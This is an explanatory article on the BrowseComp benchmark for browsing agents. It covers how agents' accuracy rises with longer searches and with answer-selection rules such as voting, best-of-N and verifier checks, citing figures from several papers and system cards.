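# BrowseComp: how browsing agents' accuracy rises with test-time compute and combined answers

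## What is BrowseComp, and what did OpenAI report about compute and accuracy?

BrowseComp (short for "Browsing Competition") is a benchmark of 1,266 questions for browsing agents, language models that repeatedly search the web and read pages until they give an answer. Jason Wei and colleagues at OpenAI released it in April 2025 with a paper, *BrowseComp: A Simple Yet Challenging Benchmark for Browsing Agents*. Each question has a short answer that is hard to find but easy to check. Deep Research, OpenAI's browsing agent, got about half of them right, far more than any other model in the paper.

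Wei and his colleagues also found that Deep Research's accuracy rose smoothly as it used more computation on each question, and rose further when they combined answers from up to 64 separate runs. The OpenAI figures below come from other people's accounts of the paper, which cover the benchmark's questions much more fully than the compute experiments.

### How a browsing agent works

An invented question in the style of BrowseComp is "Which lighthouse lost its last keeper in the 1980s, shares its name with a local cheese, and once employed a keeper who later published a book of poems?" A language model without tools can only answer from what it learned in training, but a browsing agent can look for the answer online. Many research agents follow a pattern called ReAct, in which the model writes out a thought, takes an action, reads the result and then repeats the cycle. The search agent in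 *Argus* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2026) has three possible actions. It can search, which returns the top ten results from a web search engine, visit a page, which returns a summary of the page, or answer, which ends the run.

In the lighthouse example, an agent might search for poets who had kept lighthouses, open a page about one of them, note where that person worked, and search for each of those places together with the word "cheese". If nothing fits, it tries another poet. An attempt is one complete, independent run that ends in an answer, and a tool call is a single use of a search or page-reading tool during that run.

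Deep Research has a larger set of tools. According to OpenAI's system card, *Deep research*, the company used reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) on browsing tasks to train the model to search, click, scroll, read files, run Python code for calculations, and reason over many websites. Some of these tasks had known answers that a program could grade automatically. BrowseComp questions have the same form, so the benchmark suits this agent's training well.

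Test-time compute is the computation a trained model uses to answer a question. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines training-time scaling as choosing the model's size and the amount of training data under a budget. It defines test-time scaling as doing extra work on a particular query, such as reasoning for longer, searching, checking, or producing several answers. For browsing agents, researchers measure this work in tokens (the small chunks of text a model reads and writes), tool calls, or attempts. There is no fixed conversion rate between these units, since a tool call that returns a long page uses many more tokens than one that returns a few search results.

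*Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) describes two basic ways to use more compute. Sequential scaling puts more compute into a single attempt, such as by raising the limit on tool calls or telling the agent to keep looking after it has proposed an answer. Parallel scaling makes several independent attempts at the same question and then chooses one answer. In a long attempt, the agent can build on what it has already found, but it can also keep following a bad early guess. Separate attempts start fresh but repeat some of the same searches.

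### Questions that are hard to find and easy to check

The people who wrote the questions, whom OpenAI calls trainers, worked backwards from the answer. According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (Allabadi, Bradbury and Malof, 2025), a trainer picked an object, such as a person, place or thing, and then chose properties that together would identify only that object. The writer of the lighthouse question would have started with a page about the lighthouse that stated all three facts. The solver starts with only the facts, each of which fits many places or people.

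Trainers then tested the difficulty of each question. InfoQ (2025), in *OpenAI Launches BrowseComp to Benchmark AI Agents' Web Search and Deep Research*, reports that they ran five different Google searches and confirmed that the answer was not on the first page of results. They also confirmed that GPT-4o (with and without browsing), the reasoning model o1, and an early version of Deep Research failed to answer the question. *LakeQA* (2026) reports that if another person could find the answer within ten minutes, the trainer added conditions to make the question harder.

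GPT-4o's near-zero scores are partly a result of this screening, because trainers kept questions that GPT-4o had failed. They screened the questions against o1 too, yet o1 still got almost 10% right in the final evaluation. One plausible reason is that a model's answers vary from run to run, so a single failure doesn't prove that it can't answer a question. This variation also makes repeated attempts worth trying.

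Checking an answer usually takes much less work than finding it. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives BrowseComp as an example, because solving a problem often means browsing hundreds of websites, while a checker can search directly for evidence that a proposed answer meets the conditions. Zeng's group found that on BrowseComp, the open model GLM-4.5 made about 75 tool calls on average to find a candidate answer and 18 to verify one.

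Some answers are hard to confirm, though. For *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) tried to collect web pages that support every clue in each question, and asked human annotators to confirm them. Of the 1,005 questions that reached the annotators, 830 passed. The most common problem was that the pages didn't fully support the answer and the annotators couldn't find enough additional evidence with reasonable effort. Confirming that an answer is the only correct one is even harder. A trainer can show that one lighthouse fits the clues, but can't easily rule out every other lighthouse. OpenAI encouraged trainers to write about subjects they knew and to add layers of conditions, which makes a second correct answer less likely but still possible.

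In Inspect Evals' version of BrowseComp, a second language model compares the agent's answer with the reference answer and marks it correct or incorrect. The agent also has to state its confidence, so the evaluation can measure calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are correct. Inspect Evals reran part of OpenAI's evaluation and got similar accuracies: 0.9% against OpenAI's 0.6% for GPT-4o without browsing, and 10% against 9.9% for o1, though only on the first 100 questions. The calibration errors matched less well (48% against 65% for o1), and OpenAI's paper doesn't give its formula for them.

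### How people and models scored

OpenAI also had trainers try to solve the problems. Weights & Biases, a machine-learning software company, reports in *OpenAI's new browsing benchmark* that the trainers attempted 1,255 questions and solved 29.2% within two hours. They gave up on the rest, according to the summary *Benchmarking Browsing Agents*. A question counted as solved if the trainer arrived at an answer, and 86.4% of those answers matched the reference. By the standard applied to the models, the trainers therefore scored about 25%. Some of the mismatches may be human mistakes, and others may be due to faults in the questions. OpenAI had already removed 21 questions with ambiguous or incorrect reference answers from the original 1,287.

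In a later, separate test in *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), people using only web search solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions they tried, which is close to the original figure. OpenAI's trainers had at most two hours for a question, while this group had to spend at least two hours before giving up. Still, the result is decent evidence that the questions are hard for people.

GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 0.6% to 1.9% when it could browse, so web access alone helped very little. The o1 model reached 9.9% without browsing. Deep Research scored 51.5% with a single attempt, which is the baseline for judging gains from combining attempts. Even that baseline used a lot of compute; Allabadi and her co-authors attribute the top result, of about 50%, to specialised methods and "substantial test-time compute". The best systems of 2026 score above 80%. The comparison with people is loose because a two-hour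 limit for a person has no obvious equivalent for an agent that can read many pages quickly.

The o1 result also suggests that models can answer some of these questions from memory. The problem has grown since 2025. In the *LiveBrowseComp* experiments, one newer model answered 44.5% of BrowseComp questions correctly without tools in at least one of four attempts. An agent that already suspects the right answer can use the web mainly to confirm it, so part of the rise in accuracy with compute could come from checking more guesses rather than finding new information.

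### The two findings about compute

OpenAI's first finding was that Deep Research's accuracy rose smoothly as it used more test-time compute on each question. The published accounts don't establish whether this was sequential scaling, though that is a natural reading. Weights & Biases reports that more computational effort raised accuracy, "especially via parallel sampling", without separating the two findings. *Benchmarking Browsing Agents* reports that accuracy improves with "more browsing attempts". Neither account explains how OpenAI got the agent to use more compute, whether by a limit, an instruction or something else.

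OpenAI's second and clearer finding was that accuracy rises when one answer is selected from many attempts. OpenAI made up to 64 attempts at each question and tested rules for selecting an answer, including voting among the attempts and choosing by the agent's stated confidence. According to Weights & Biases, the most effective rule was best-of-N, which takes the answer with the highest confidence. *Benchmarking Browsing Agents* gives the gain from best-of-N with 64 attempts as 15–25% over a single attempt, while Weights & Biases reports "up to 25 percent" for the voting and confidence rules as a group.

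Neither account specifies whether the 15% to 25% gain is relative or in percentage points. Starting from 51.5%, a gain of 15 to 25 percentage points would bring Deep Research to between 66.5% and 76.5%, while a relative gain would bring it to between about 59% and 64%. Either improvement is considerable for an agent whose training hasn't changed, but 64 attempts also use roughly 64 times as much compute as one.

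Best-of-N came out ahead even though Deep Research was badly overconfident and often stated high confidence in wrong answers, because the method only needs confidence to tend to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Suppose an agent claims 95% confidence when it's right half the time and 80% when it's almost never right. Both numbers are too high, but the first answer is still the better choice. Ou, Li and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in *BrowseConf* with two other models on BrowseComp. Accuracy was close to zero when stated confidence was below 70%, and more than double the overall average when it was above 95%.

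Weights & Biases also reports that Deep Research solved some questions on every attempt and others on none, even after 64 trials. Choosing among the 64 answers can't help when all of them are wrong or all are right, so the whole improvement from combining attempts must come from questions that Deep Research solved only some of the time. Most of the questions it never solved still seemed solvable, since it could find supporting evidence once it had the answer. It struggled to work out what to search for.

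### What "smoothly" can mean

A smooth rise could have many shapes. The one that researchers often look for in scaling experiments is a steady gain for each doubling of compute:

accuracy = a + b × log₂(compute)

Here a is the accuracy at one unit of compute, and b is the number of percentage points each doubling adds. The curve is a straight line on a logarithmic compute axis, where equal distances stand for equal multiples (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on). On an ordinary axis, it rises steeply at first and then more slowly, so accuracy can keep rising even as returns diminish.

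*Argus* describes a system that sends out many search agents and has another model, the Navigator, assemble their evidence. Its accuracy on BrowseComp rose from 55.0% at 0.4 million tokens per question to 86.2% at 25.6 million. That is 31.2 points over six doublings, or 5.2 points per doubling on average. The first doubling takes 0.4 million extra tokens and the last takes 12.8 million. At that average rate, each point gained takes about 77,000 extra tokens in the first doubling and about 2.5 million in the last, 32 times as many.

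Zhang and colleagues found that a logarithmic curve fits their data well and saw "no sign of flattening" at the largest budget. Their own numbers make extrapolation risky, however. The system scored 74.5% with eight initial search agents, so if token use grows in proportion to the number of agents, the first three doublings added 19.5 points and the last three added 11.7. Some of the early gain probably comes from adding the Navigator, since the starting score of 55.0% is also what a search agent scores alone. The logarithmic trend also can't continue indefinitely, because at 5.2 points per doubling, *Argus* would pass 100% in fewer than three more doublings.

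The published accounts of Deep Research don't give enough information to calculate how much more compute another point of accuracy would take. InfoQ, Weights & Biases and *Benchmarking Browsing Agents* all leave out the units of compute, the accuracy at each level of effort, and how much compute a typical attempt used. Without those numbers, the smooth curve shows only that accuracy rose with effort.

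## Does an agent answer more questions when it searches for longer?

Agents usually answer more questions correctly when they search for longer, but the gains shrink as the search goes on, and some agents do no better when allowed more compute. Since OpenAI's result, other groups have varied the compute in a single attempt by changing the effort setting, limiting tool calls or tokens, or telling the agent to keep going. The most informative experiments keep the model, the questions and the search tool the same.

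### Effort settings on a fixed set of documents

The live web changes from day to day, and commercial search engines' ranking methods aren't public, so two runs can differ for reasons unrelated to compute. Chen and colleagues' BrowseComp-Plus avoids this problem by having the agent answer 830 BrowseComp questions using a fixed collection of 100,195 documents. For each question, the collection holds about six documents that support the clues and about 76 distracting ones from related web searches. Each search returns the first 512 tokens of each of five documents.

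Chen and colleagues ran OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models at low, medium and high reasoning effort, a setting that affects how much the model reasons before it answers. They paired the smaller model, gpt-oss-20B, with Qwen3-Embed-8B, a retriever, which picks documents for the search tool by matching texts by meaning. At low effort, gpt-oss-20B averaged 1.87 searches per question and scored 13.37%. It averaged 13.64 searches and scored 29.88% at medium effort, and averaged 23.87 searches and scored 34.58% at high effort.

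Dividing each gain in accuracy by the number of times the searches doubled gives the slope b in the logarithmic formula. This is a calculation from the published figures, not a result that Chen and colleagues report:

- Low to medium effort: (29.88 − 13.37) / log₂(13.64 / 1.87) = 16.51 / 2.87 ≈ 5.8 points per doubling
- Medium to high effort: (34.58 − 29.88) / log₂(23.87 / 13.64) = 4.70 / 0.81 ≈ 5.8 points per doubling

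Each extra search adds about 1.4 points in the first step and less than half a point in the second.

The match between the two slopes could easily be a coincidence, because it rests on only three data points. If the gain in the second step had been two points smaller or larger, which is well within the range of chance for 830 questions, the second slope would have been 3.3 or 8.3. The same calculation for the larger gpt-oss-120B, and for BM25, an older retriever that matches words, gives less tidy results:

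| Model and retriever | Accuracy at low, medium, high effort | Searches per question | Points per doubling in each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B, BM25 | 4.1%, 16.4%, 21.1% | 1.9, 13.7, 26.9 | 4.3, 4.8 |
| gpt-oss-20B, Qwen3-Embed-8B | 13.4%, 29.9%, 34.6% | 1.9, 13.6, 23.9 | 5.8, 5.8 |
| gpt-oss-120B, BM25 | 9.5%, 23.7%, 28.7% | 2.1, 9.7, 19.5 | 6.3, 4.9 |
| gpt-oss-120B, Qwen3-Embed-8B | 24.9%, 37.6%, 42.9% | 2.2, 9.6, 18.4 | 6.0, 5.7 |

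Accuracy rose in all eight steps, by roughly four to six points per doubling, which is better evidence for a steady rise than the exact match in one row.

The extra searches also found more of the right documents. For gpt-oss-20B with the better retriever, the share of supporting documents found at some point in the attempt rose from 17% to 41% and then 49%. But higher effort means more reasoning as well as more searching, so the model may also be writing better queries or using each result better. This experiment can't separate those effects.

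### Larger limits and instructions to continue

A cap on tool calls limits searching more directly, but it only matters if the agent would otherwise exceed it. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) limited Gemini 2.5 Pro to 10, 30 and 100 uses of each tool on BrowseComp, and it scored 10.3%, 10.5% and 12.6% respectively. At the highest limit, it made only about 14 searches and opened one or two pages per question. It usually stopped with most of its allowed calls unused because it had settled on an answer or run out of ideas.

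These results don't fit the pattern from BrowseComp-Plus well. When the limit rose from 10 to 30, the average number of searches rose from 7.9 to 13.8, but accuracy barely changed. When the limit rose from 30 to 100, accuracy rose by two points with almost no extra searching. Differences of this size are close to the variation between repeated runs, so Gemini 2.5 Pro probably got little from the extra searches it did make.

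Zeng and colleagues found the same problem with open models. When they raised the limit for Qwen3-2507 from 15 calls to 50, the model made only slightly more calls and its accuracy fell. They then tried budget forcing, in which the system allows the agent more tool calls after it gives a final answer and tells it to explore other routes or search strategies. In the lighthouse example, an agent that had settled on one lighthouse would have to look for other candidates before answering again.

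One round of budget forcing more than doubled GLM-4.5's tool use and raised its accuracy from 19% to 27%. Qwen3-2507's accuracy rose from 8% to 18% over several rounds. Further rounds helped less, and too many lowered accuracy. Zeng and colleagues tested up to two extensions of 50 calls for GLM-4.5 and up to seven extensions of 15 calls for Qwen3-2507. The best settings used one extension for GLM-4.5 and five for Qwen3-2507.

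These experiments used a random sample of 100 BrowseComp questions, so GLM-4.5's improvement amounts to eight more correct answers. An improvement of that size could partly be luck, especially when the researchers report the best of several settings. The broader pattern is more convincing because forcing helped two models and greatly increased tool use.

Zeng and colleagues suggest that the models struggle to reason coherently over very long attempts. Budget forcing may also hurt accuracy because it tells the agent to continue even when its first answer was right, and the agent may then replace that answer with a wrong one.

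Liu's group tried a gentler method, the Budget Tracker, which shows the agent how many searches and page visits it has used and how many remain. With a limit of 100, the tracker raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 12.6% to 14.6%. With a limit of 10, the agent with the tracker scored 12.8%, about the same as the ordinary agent with a limit of 100, and cost 31% less per question. The gains were small, but they appeared for all three models on all three benchmarks in the comparison. When the researchers also told the agent to continue after it had answered, the agent with the tracker kept improving after the ordinary agent had levelled off. The early plateau is therefore partly due to how the agent manages its budget, and a better set-up can delay it.

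### Longer attempts through context compaction

Very long attempts run into another limit, the language model's context window, which is the most text it can take in at once. A browsing agent fills this window quickly with search results and web pages. Context compaction lets the agent continue beyond it. When the text reaches a set length, the model summarises its work and carries on from the summary. For the lighthouse question, the summary might list the candidates the agent has ruled out and the poets it still has to check.

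Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a BrowseComp experiment that used this method. The best-scoring set-up triggered compaction at 50,000 tokens. Anthropic capped the total tokens the model could use on a question, told the model the cap in advance, and asked for an answer when the model reached it. Accuracy rose for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 as Anthropic raised the cap from 1 million to 10 million tokens, but the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not improve.

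Compute rose less than the tenfold increase in the cap, since most questions didn't use the full allowance. The best Opus 4.6 result, 83.7%, used an average of 1.11 million tokens per question, according to Anthropic's later system card for Claude Mythos Preview. The higher cap mainly helped with very hard questions, where the agent would otherwise have had to stop and answer. Raising the cap can't help much if an agent rarely reaches the lower cap or makes no progress after reaching it.

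Why did Sonnet 4.5 gain nothing? Anthropic doesn't isolate the cause, but a model has to write useful summaries and choose sensible new searches to benefit from a longer attempt. *BrowseComp-V³* offers a similar comparison on a variant with images: *BrowseComp-V³* (2026) found that a higher limit on turns helped the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL more than the 8-billion version. (A turn is one round of the agent's loop.)

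How an agent stores its findings also affects its score. In tests for the Claude Opus 4.5 system card, Anthropic compared two set-ups on BrowseComp-Plus. Both deleted old search results to free up space in the context window, and one also had a memory tool for saving notes outside it. The memory tool raised Opus 4.5's score from 67.6% to 72.9% and Sonnet 4.5's from 60.4% to 67.2%, though each figure comes from a single run. Sonnet 4.5 could therefore benefit from better handling of long attempts, even though a higher token cap didn't help it in the later experiment.

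In the Opus 4.6 experiment, the model was 20 percentage points more accurate than Opus 4.5 when both used the same average number of tokens. The type of compute also matters. Opus 4.6 did better on BrowseComp with adaptive thinking, a mode meant to allow more reasoning, switched off.

### From one search turn to 25

OpenRouter, a company that provides access to many AI models, has tested newer models with much tighter limits. OpenRouter's *BrowseComp search results on OpenRouter* (2026) covers runs with budgets of 1, 5 and 25 search turns. With the Perplexity search engine, the August results for two leading models were:

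| Model | 1 turn | 5 turns | 25 turns | Cost per question, 1 to 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 35.8% | 66.5% | 89.0% | $0.14 to $0.99 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.3% | 65.2% | 82.4% | $0.20 to $0.50 |

Opus 5's accuracy rose about 13 points with each doubling of the turn limit from 1 to 5, and about 10 points with each doubling from 5 to 25. GPT-5.6 Sol led by more than ten points at a limit of one turn, but Opus 5 led by almost seven at 25.

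The steep rise at the low end is partly due to OpenRouter counting unfinished attempts as wrong. In its published example, a run with a small budget made two broad searches and ended without giving an answer. Some of the improvement from one turn to five may therefore come from giving the agent time to finish. That is a real benefit, but budget forcing tests a different one, the benefit of searching more after the agent already has a candidate answer.

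OpenRouter's agents also read only search excerpts, not full pages, so they may need more searches than an ordinary browsing agent. The question sets varied in size, from 99 to 1,241 questions among the ten best configurations. Neither problem is likely to explain Opus 5's 53-point rise, but both make the exact slope hard to compare with the one from BrowseComp-Plus.

Turns are also an uncertain measure of work, since an agent can make several tool calls in one turn. *Search More, Think Less* (2026) reports that its agent outperformed MiroThinker, which scored 41.2% in 206 steps, while taking less than a third as many steps. But its agent averaged 3.5 tool calls per step, so a third of 206 steps would contain about 240 calls. If MiroThinker made one call per step, the two agents did a similar amount of searching. *W&D* (2026) found that parallel calls reduced the number of turns an agent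 needed, but more calls per turn didn't always improve accuracy when the turn limit was already high.

### Is the extra searching what raises accuracy?

Anthropic's *How we built our multi agent research system*, published in June 2025, reports that token use alone explained 80% of the variance in BrowseComp performance. Adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model brought the total to 95%. Token use therefore predicts most of the differences in performance, but this doesn't show that tokens caused 80% of the correct answers, or that giving an agent more tokens would produce the predicted gain.

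In BrowseComp-Plus, GPT-5 and o3 made more than 20 searches per question and scored far above Qwen3-32B, which made about one. Chen and colleagues interpret this as a test-time scaling effect, but these models also differ in size and training, so stronger models may simply search more. Models that search more also don't always score higher. With the same retriever, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 36.8% with 9 searches per question, while gpt-oss-20B at high effort scored 34.6% with 24.

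The difficulty of a question also affects how long an attempt lasts. *LiveBrowseComp* found a large group of BrowseComp questions that agents finished in very few turns, often just by confirming a guess. On harder questions, agents search more and still fail more often. Comparing attempts across questions could therefore make long attempts look harmful even if every extra search helped. Experiments that vary the budget on the same questions avoid this problem, so they deserve more weight than the 80% figure.

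Those experiments support a causal effect, at least for agents that use the extra budget well. But searching helps by giving the agent evidence, and a better search tool can provide more of it without extra searches. When Chen and colleagues replaced BM25 with Qwen3-Embed-8B, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 55.9% to 70.1%, while its searches fell from 23.2 to 21.7 per question. For gpt-oss-20B, accuracy was almost nine points higher with Qwen3-Embed-8B at medium effort than with BM25 at high effort, with about half as many searches.

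Chen and colleagues also gave GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B all the supporting documents for each question, so the models didn't need to search. GPT-4.1 answered 93.49% correctly, compared with 14.58% when it searched with BM25. Qwen3-32B reached 83.25%, up from 10.36% with the better retriever. These results may overstate what a perfect search engine would achieve, because the test also removed the distracting documents and the benchmark includes only questions for which annotators could confirm the evidence. Even so, both models could answer most of these questions once they had the right pages, so their main difficulty was finding those pages.

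Accuracy also depends on the part of the system that reads the pages. Zeng and colleagues used a second model to organise search results for GLM-4.5. When they replaced that model, K2, with the weaker GPT-4o-mini, accuracy fell from 19% to 12%, although the agent made a similar number of calls. In OpenRouter's tests, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 57.0% with five turns on the search engine Perplexity and 56.0% with 25 turns on another, Parallel.

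A better model can also raise accuracy. The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents* reports that upgrading from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 helped more than doubling Sonnet 3.7's token budget did. In a later comparison, Claude Mythos Preview scored 86.9% on BrowseComp with an average of 226,000 tokens per question, while Opus 4.6 scored 83.7% with almost five times as many. Leaked answers may have helped with some questions, but the comparison still shows that token use is a poor predictor of accuracy across different models.

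## How does combining several attempts help, and which rule chooses best?

An agent that fails a question once may succeed on another try, so several attempts are much more likely to include a right answer. A rule must then choose one answer without knowing which is right, and much of the possible gain is lost at this step. Rules that use confidence or check the answers usually beat a majority vote, but no rule is best in every experiment.

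### Three rules for choosing

Suppose an agent makes N attempts at the lighthouse question. Attempt i ends in an answer aᵢ with a confidence cᵢ. The confidence can come from the agent itself or from a verifier, a model that checks a proposed answer and scores it. The three rules are:

- Majority voting: choose the answer a with the largest Σ 1[aᵢ = a], where 1[aᵢ = a] is 1 if attempt i gave answer a and 0 if it didn't.
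- Confidence-weighted voting: choose the answer a with the largest Σ cᵢ × 1[aᵢ = a].
- Best-of-N: choose the answer aᵢ from the attempt with the largest cᵢ.

They can all disagree. Here are six attempts that named three different lighthouses:

| Answer | Confidence of each attempt | Votes | Total confidence | Highest confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20, 25, 30 | 3 | 75 | 30 |
| B | 70, 60 | 2 | 130 | 70 |
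| C | 90 | 1 | 90 | 90 |

Majority voting picks A, confidence-weighted voting picks B, and best-of-N picks C.

*Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) uses a weighted vote that covers the range between these rules. The vote gives attempt i a weight proportional to exp(cᵢ / T), where T is an adjustable "temperature". A very large T makes all the weights nearly equal, which gives majority voting. If T is very small, almost all the weight goes to the most confident attempt, which is best-of-N. In the lighthouse example, T = 100 picks A, T = 50 picks B and T = 10 picks C.

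### Pass@K and the smooth curve

Pass@K is the share of questions for which at least one of K attempts is correct. It isn't a way to choose an answer, because it depends on already knowing the right one, but it is the upper limit for any rule that picks one of the K answers. If an agent solves a question with probability p on each independent attempt, it fails K times in a row with probability (1 − p)^K, so:

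Pass@K = 1 − (1 − p)^K

An agent with a 5% chance of solving a question in one attempt has a 34% chance of solving it at least once in 8 attempts and an 81% chance in 32.

For a single question, this curve is far from a straight line on a logarithmic axis. It stays low, climbs steeply when K is around 0.7/p, and then flattens near 100%. Harder questions climb later, and averaging over easy and hard questions smooths out the steps. Take a made-up benchmark with equal numbers of three kinds of question:

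| Attempts | p = 0.5 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.02 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% | 2% | 21% |
| 4 | 94% | 34% | 8% | 45% |
| 16 | 100% | 81% | 28% | 70% |
| 64 | 100% | 100% | 73% | 91% |

The average rises by 21 to 25 points each time the number of attempts quadruples, although none of the three groups rises that steadily. A smooth curve can therefore come from the mix of questions in the benchmark, and a different mix would give a different slope. The same averaging may help explain why accuracy also rises smoothly when agents search for longer.

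Zeng and colleagues found that GLM-4.5's Pass@K on 100 BrowseComp questions rose from 16% with one attempt to 67% with 32, or about 10 points per doubling. If every question had a 16% chance of being solved on each attempt, Pass@32 would be above 99%, so the questions must vary widely in difficulty for this model.

The gains from more attempts shrink when few questions of medium difficulty remain. In *ArcticSwarm*, Yoon, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran an agent based on the open model Qwen 3.5-27B 40 times on all 830 BrowseComp-Plus questions. It solved 21.2% of them every time and never solved 13.5%. Pass@K rose from 54.1% with one attempt to 86.5% with 40. The first doubling added 9.1 points, and the last, from 20 to 40 attempts, added 3.4.

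### Why majority voting levels off

As the number of attempts grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches the probability that the agent gives that answer on a single attempt. A large vote therefore picks the agent's most likely answer, whether or not it is correct.

Suppose an agent solves each of two questions in 30% of its attempts, and the answer to each is a lighthouse. On the first question, the wrong attempts are spread over many lighthouses, none of which gets more than 10% of the votes, so a vote over many attempts almost always picks the right one. On the second, 40% of attempts name the same famous but wrong lighthouse, so the vote almost always picks that one and does worse than a single attempt. However many attempts the agent makes, voting can't raise accuracy above the share of questions for which the right answer is the most common.

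In the 40-attempt experiment, increasing the number of attempts from 10 to 40 raised majority voting's score from 61.3% to 63.5%, while Pass@K rose by almost eight points. Yoon and colleagues found that repeated attempts often converged on the same wrong answer. Repeated attempts also retrieved many of the same passages. In a similar experiment with another agent, one attempt retrieved 81 different passages on average, but ten together retrieved 362, rather than the 810 they would have found without overlap.

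With 32 attempts, GLM-4.5's majority vote reached only 41%, 26 points below its Pass@32. The gap was larger for Qwen3-2507, at 22% against 74%, and K2 scored 15% against 43%. These agents often found the right answer in at least one attempt, but majority voting often failed to select it. Outside browsing, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that agreement only weakly predicted whether the majority answer was correct, with no correlation above 0.6 in the 12 settings tested.

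### Paying for checks instead of more attempts

Zeng's group turned the search agent into a verifier by changing its instructions. The verifier lists the conditions in the question, searches for evidence that a candidate answer meets each one, and scores the answer by the share it confirms. If a question asks for a lighthouse that lost its last keeper in the 1980s, shares its name with a cheese, and has a link to a poet, a lighthouse with only the first two confirmed would score 2/3.

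GLM-4.5 scored 35.7% by majority vote over 16 attempts. Another 16 attempts raised this to 40.8% and took about 560 more tool calls per question. When the researchers instead had a verifier check the answers from the first 16 attempts and weighted the votes by its scores, accuracy reached 45% with about 100 extra calls per question. Verification took roughly 11 extra calls for each point gained, compared with 110 for more attempts.

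The 35.7% starting point almost certainly comes from 16 attempts. Zeng and colleagues attributed it to eight in their October 2025 preprint. The version published at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, changes this to 16 in one sentence but not in the next. Its other results support 16, because they put majority voting with eight attempts at about 31%.

As a verifier, GLM-4.5 needs only about a quarter as many calls to check an answer as it needs to find one. In an experiment with eight attempts per question, the searches used 284 calls per question and checking all eight answers added 50. Choosing the answer with the highest verifier score (Best-of-8) reached 39.0% accuracy, compared with 30.6% for majority voting. Checking each answer several times and averaging the scores raised accuracy to 42.0% but brought the total to 498 calls per question.

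For an accuracy of 40% on 100 questions, the standard error is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 100), or about 5 points, so the five-point gain from 16 more attempts could easily be luck. The verifier's advantage over majority voting is better supported because it appeared in three separate samples of 100. With eight attempts, majority voting scored 30% to 32% and best-of-8 scored 38% to 40%. A perfect choice among the eight answers would have averaged 48% (pass@8), so the verifier closed about half the gap between majority voting and a perfect choice.

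A verifier helps much less when checking an answer is as hard as finding it. On xbench-DeepSearch, another search benchmark, a verifier raised GLM-4.5's score only from 67.6% to 68.0%. Some of its questions ask for a single fact, such as a technical limit of a product on a given date, and confirming the answer means finding the same page again.

A model that searches well doesn't always verify answers well. Tongyi DeepResearch, a model built for browsing, scored 43% on BrowseComp with one attempt, far above GLM-4.5's 19%, but it performed poorly as a verifier. Zeng's group therefore used GLM-4.5 to score the answers from 16 Tongyi attempts, and voting weighted by those scores reached 69% accuracy.

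### Using the agent's own confidence

An agent can also output a confidence score for its answer with almost no extra computation. In BrowseConf, Ou and colleagues used this score to decide whether the agent should try again. The agent stops if the score reaches a threshold and otherwise starts again, up to ten times. If no attempt reaches the threshold, the system returns the answer with the highest score, as in best-of-N. The researchers set the threshold using 500 questions from a different dataset rather than tuning it on BrowseComp.

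| Method on BrowseComp | gpt-oss-120b | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 33.8% | 29.5% |
| Majority vote of ten | 47.5% | 36.7% |
| Confidence-weighted vote of ten | 52.2% | 38.7% |
| Retry when unsure | 52.1% (3.76 attempts) | 41.3% (5.67 attempts) |
| Retry when unsure, avoiding earlier answers | 54.5% (3.87 attempts) | 41.8% (5.72 attempts) |
| Pass@10 | 70.3% | 68.6% |

For gpt-oss-120b, plain retrying matched the weighted vote with fewer than four attempts on average instead of ten. It needs fewer attempts mostly because it doesn't repeat questions that the agent answers confidently the first time. Starting over can also lead to the right answer after an attempt has gone wrong. In one published example, the agent gave a wrong answer after more than 70 rounds of searching, then started over and found the right one in 18.

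The best results came from also showing the agent its earlier low-confidence answers and telling it not to repeat them. This is risky, because a rejected answer may be right. On a Chinese version of the benchmark, DeepSeek-V3.1's accuracy was 54.3% with this method, compared with 59.2% with plain retrying.

gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-V3.1 found the right answer at least once in ten attempts (Pass@10) almost equally often, but DeepSeek-V3.1 was worse at selecting it. The weighted vote closed half of the gap between single-attempt accuracy and Pass@10 for gpt-oss-120b, but only about a quarter for DeepSeek-V3.1.

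Both models were badly overconfident. When they stated 90% to 94% confidence, even the more accurate one was right only 53% of the time. Best-of-N can work despite this, as it did with Deep Research, because it uses only the order of the confidence scores.

Weighted voting is more sensitive because it also depends on how far apart the scores are. Suppose the agent in the lighthouse example becomes overconfident and gives A scores of 88, 89 and 90, B scores of 95 and 94, and C a score of 98. The order is the same, so best-of-N still picks C. But the totals are now 267 for A, 189 for B and 98 for C, so the weighted vote switches from B to A, the answer that majority voting also picks.

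Ou and colleagues compare confidence with accuracy across different questions, so their results don't show whether a higher confidence score indicates the better of several answers to the same question. An agent could be more confident on easy questions without being able to tell its right answers to a hard question from its wrong ones.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *LoHoSearch*. They made 16 attempts with DeepSeek-V4-Flash at each of 544 search questions designed to be harder than BrowseComp. Accuracy was 9.3% with one attempt and 24.6% with best-of-N, which beat both kinds of voting. Choosing by confidence therefore more than doubled accuracy, even though the model's calibration error was 48%. At least one attempt was right on 38.3% of the questions (pass@16), so best-of-N missed many right answers that the model had found.

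Voting was at a disadvantage on such hard questions. When only about one attempt in ten is right, the right answer often gets a single vote and loses to any wrong answer that appears twice. Best-of-N can still choose the right answer if the model reports more confidence in it than in any other.

### The rules side by side

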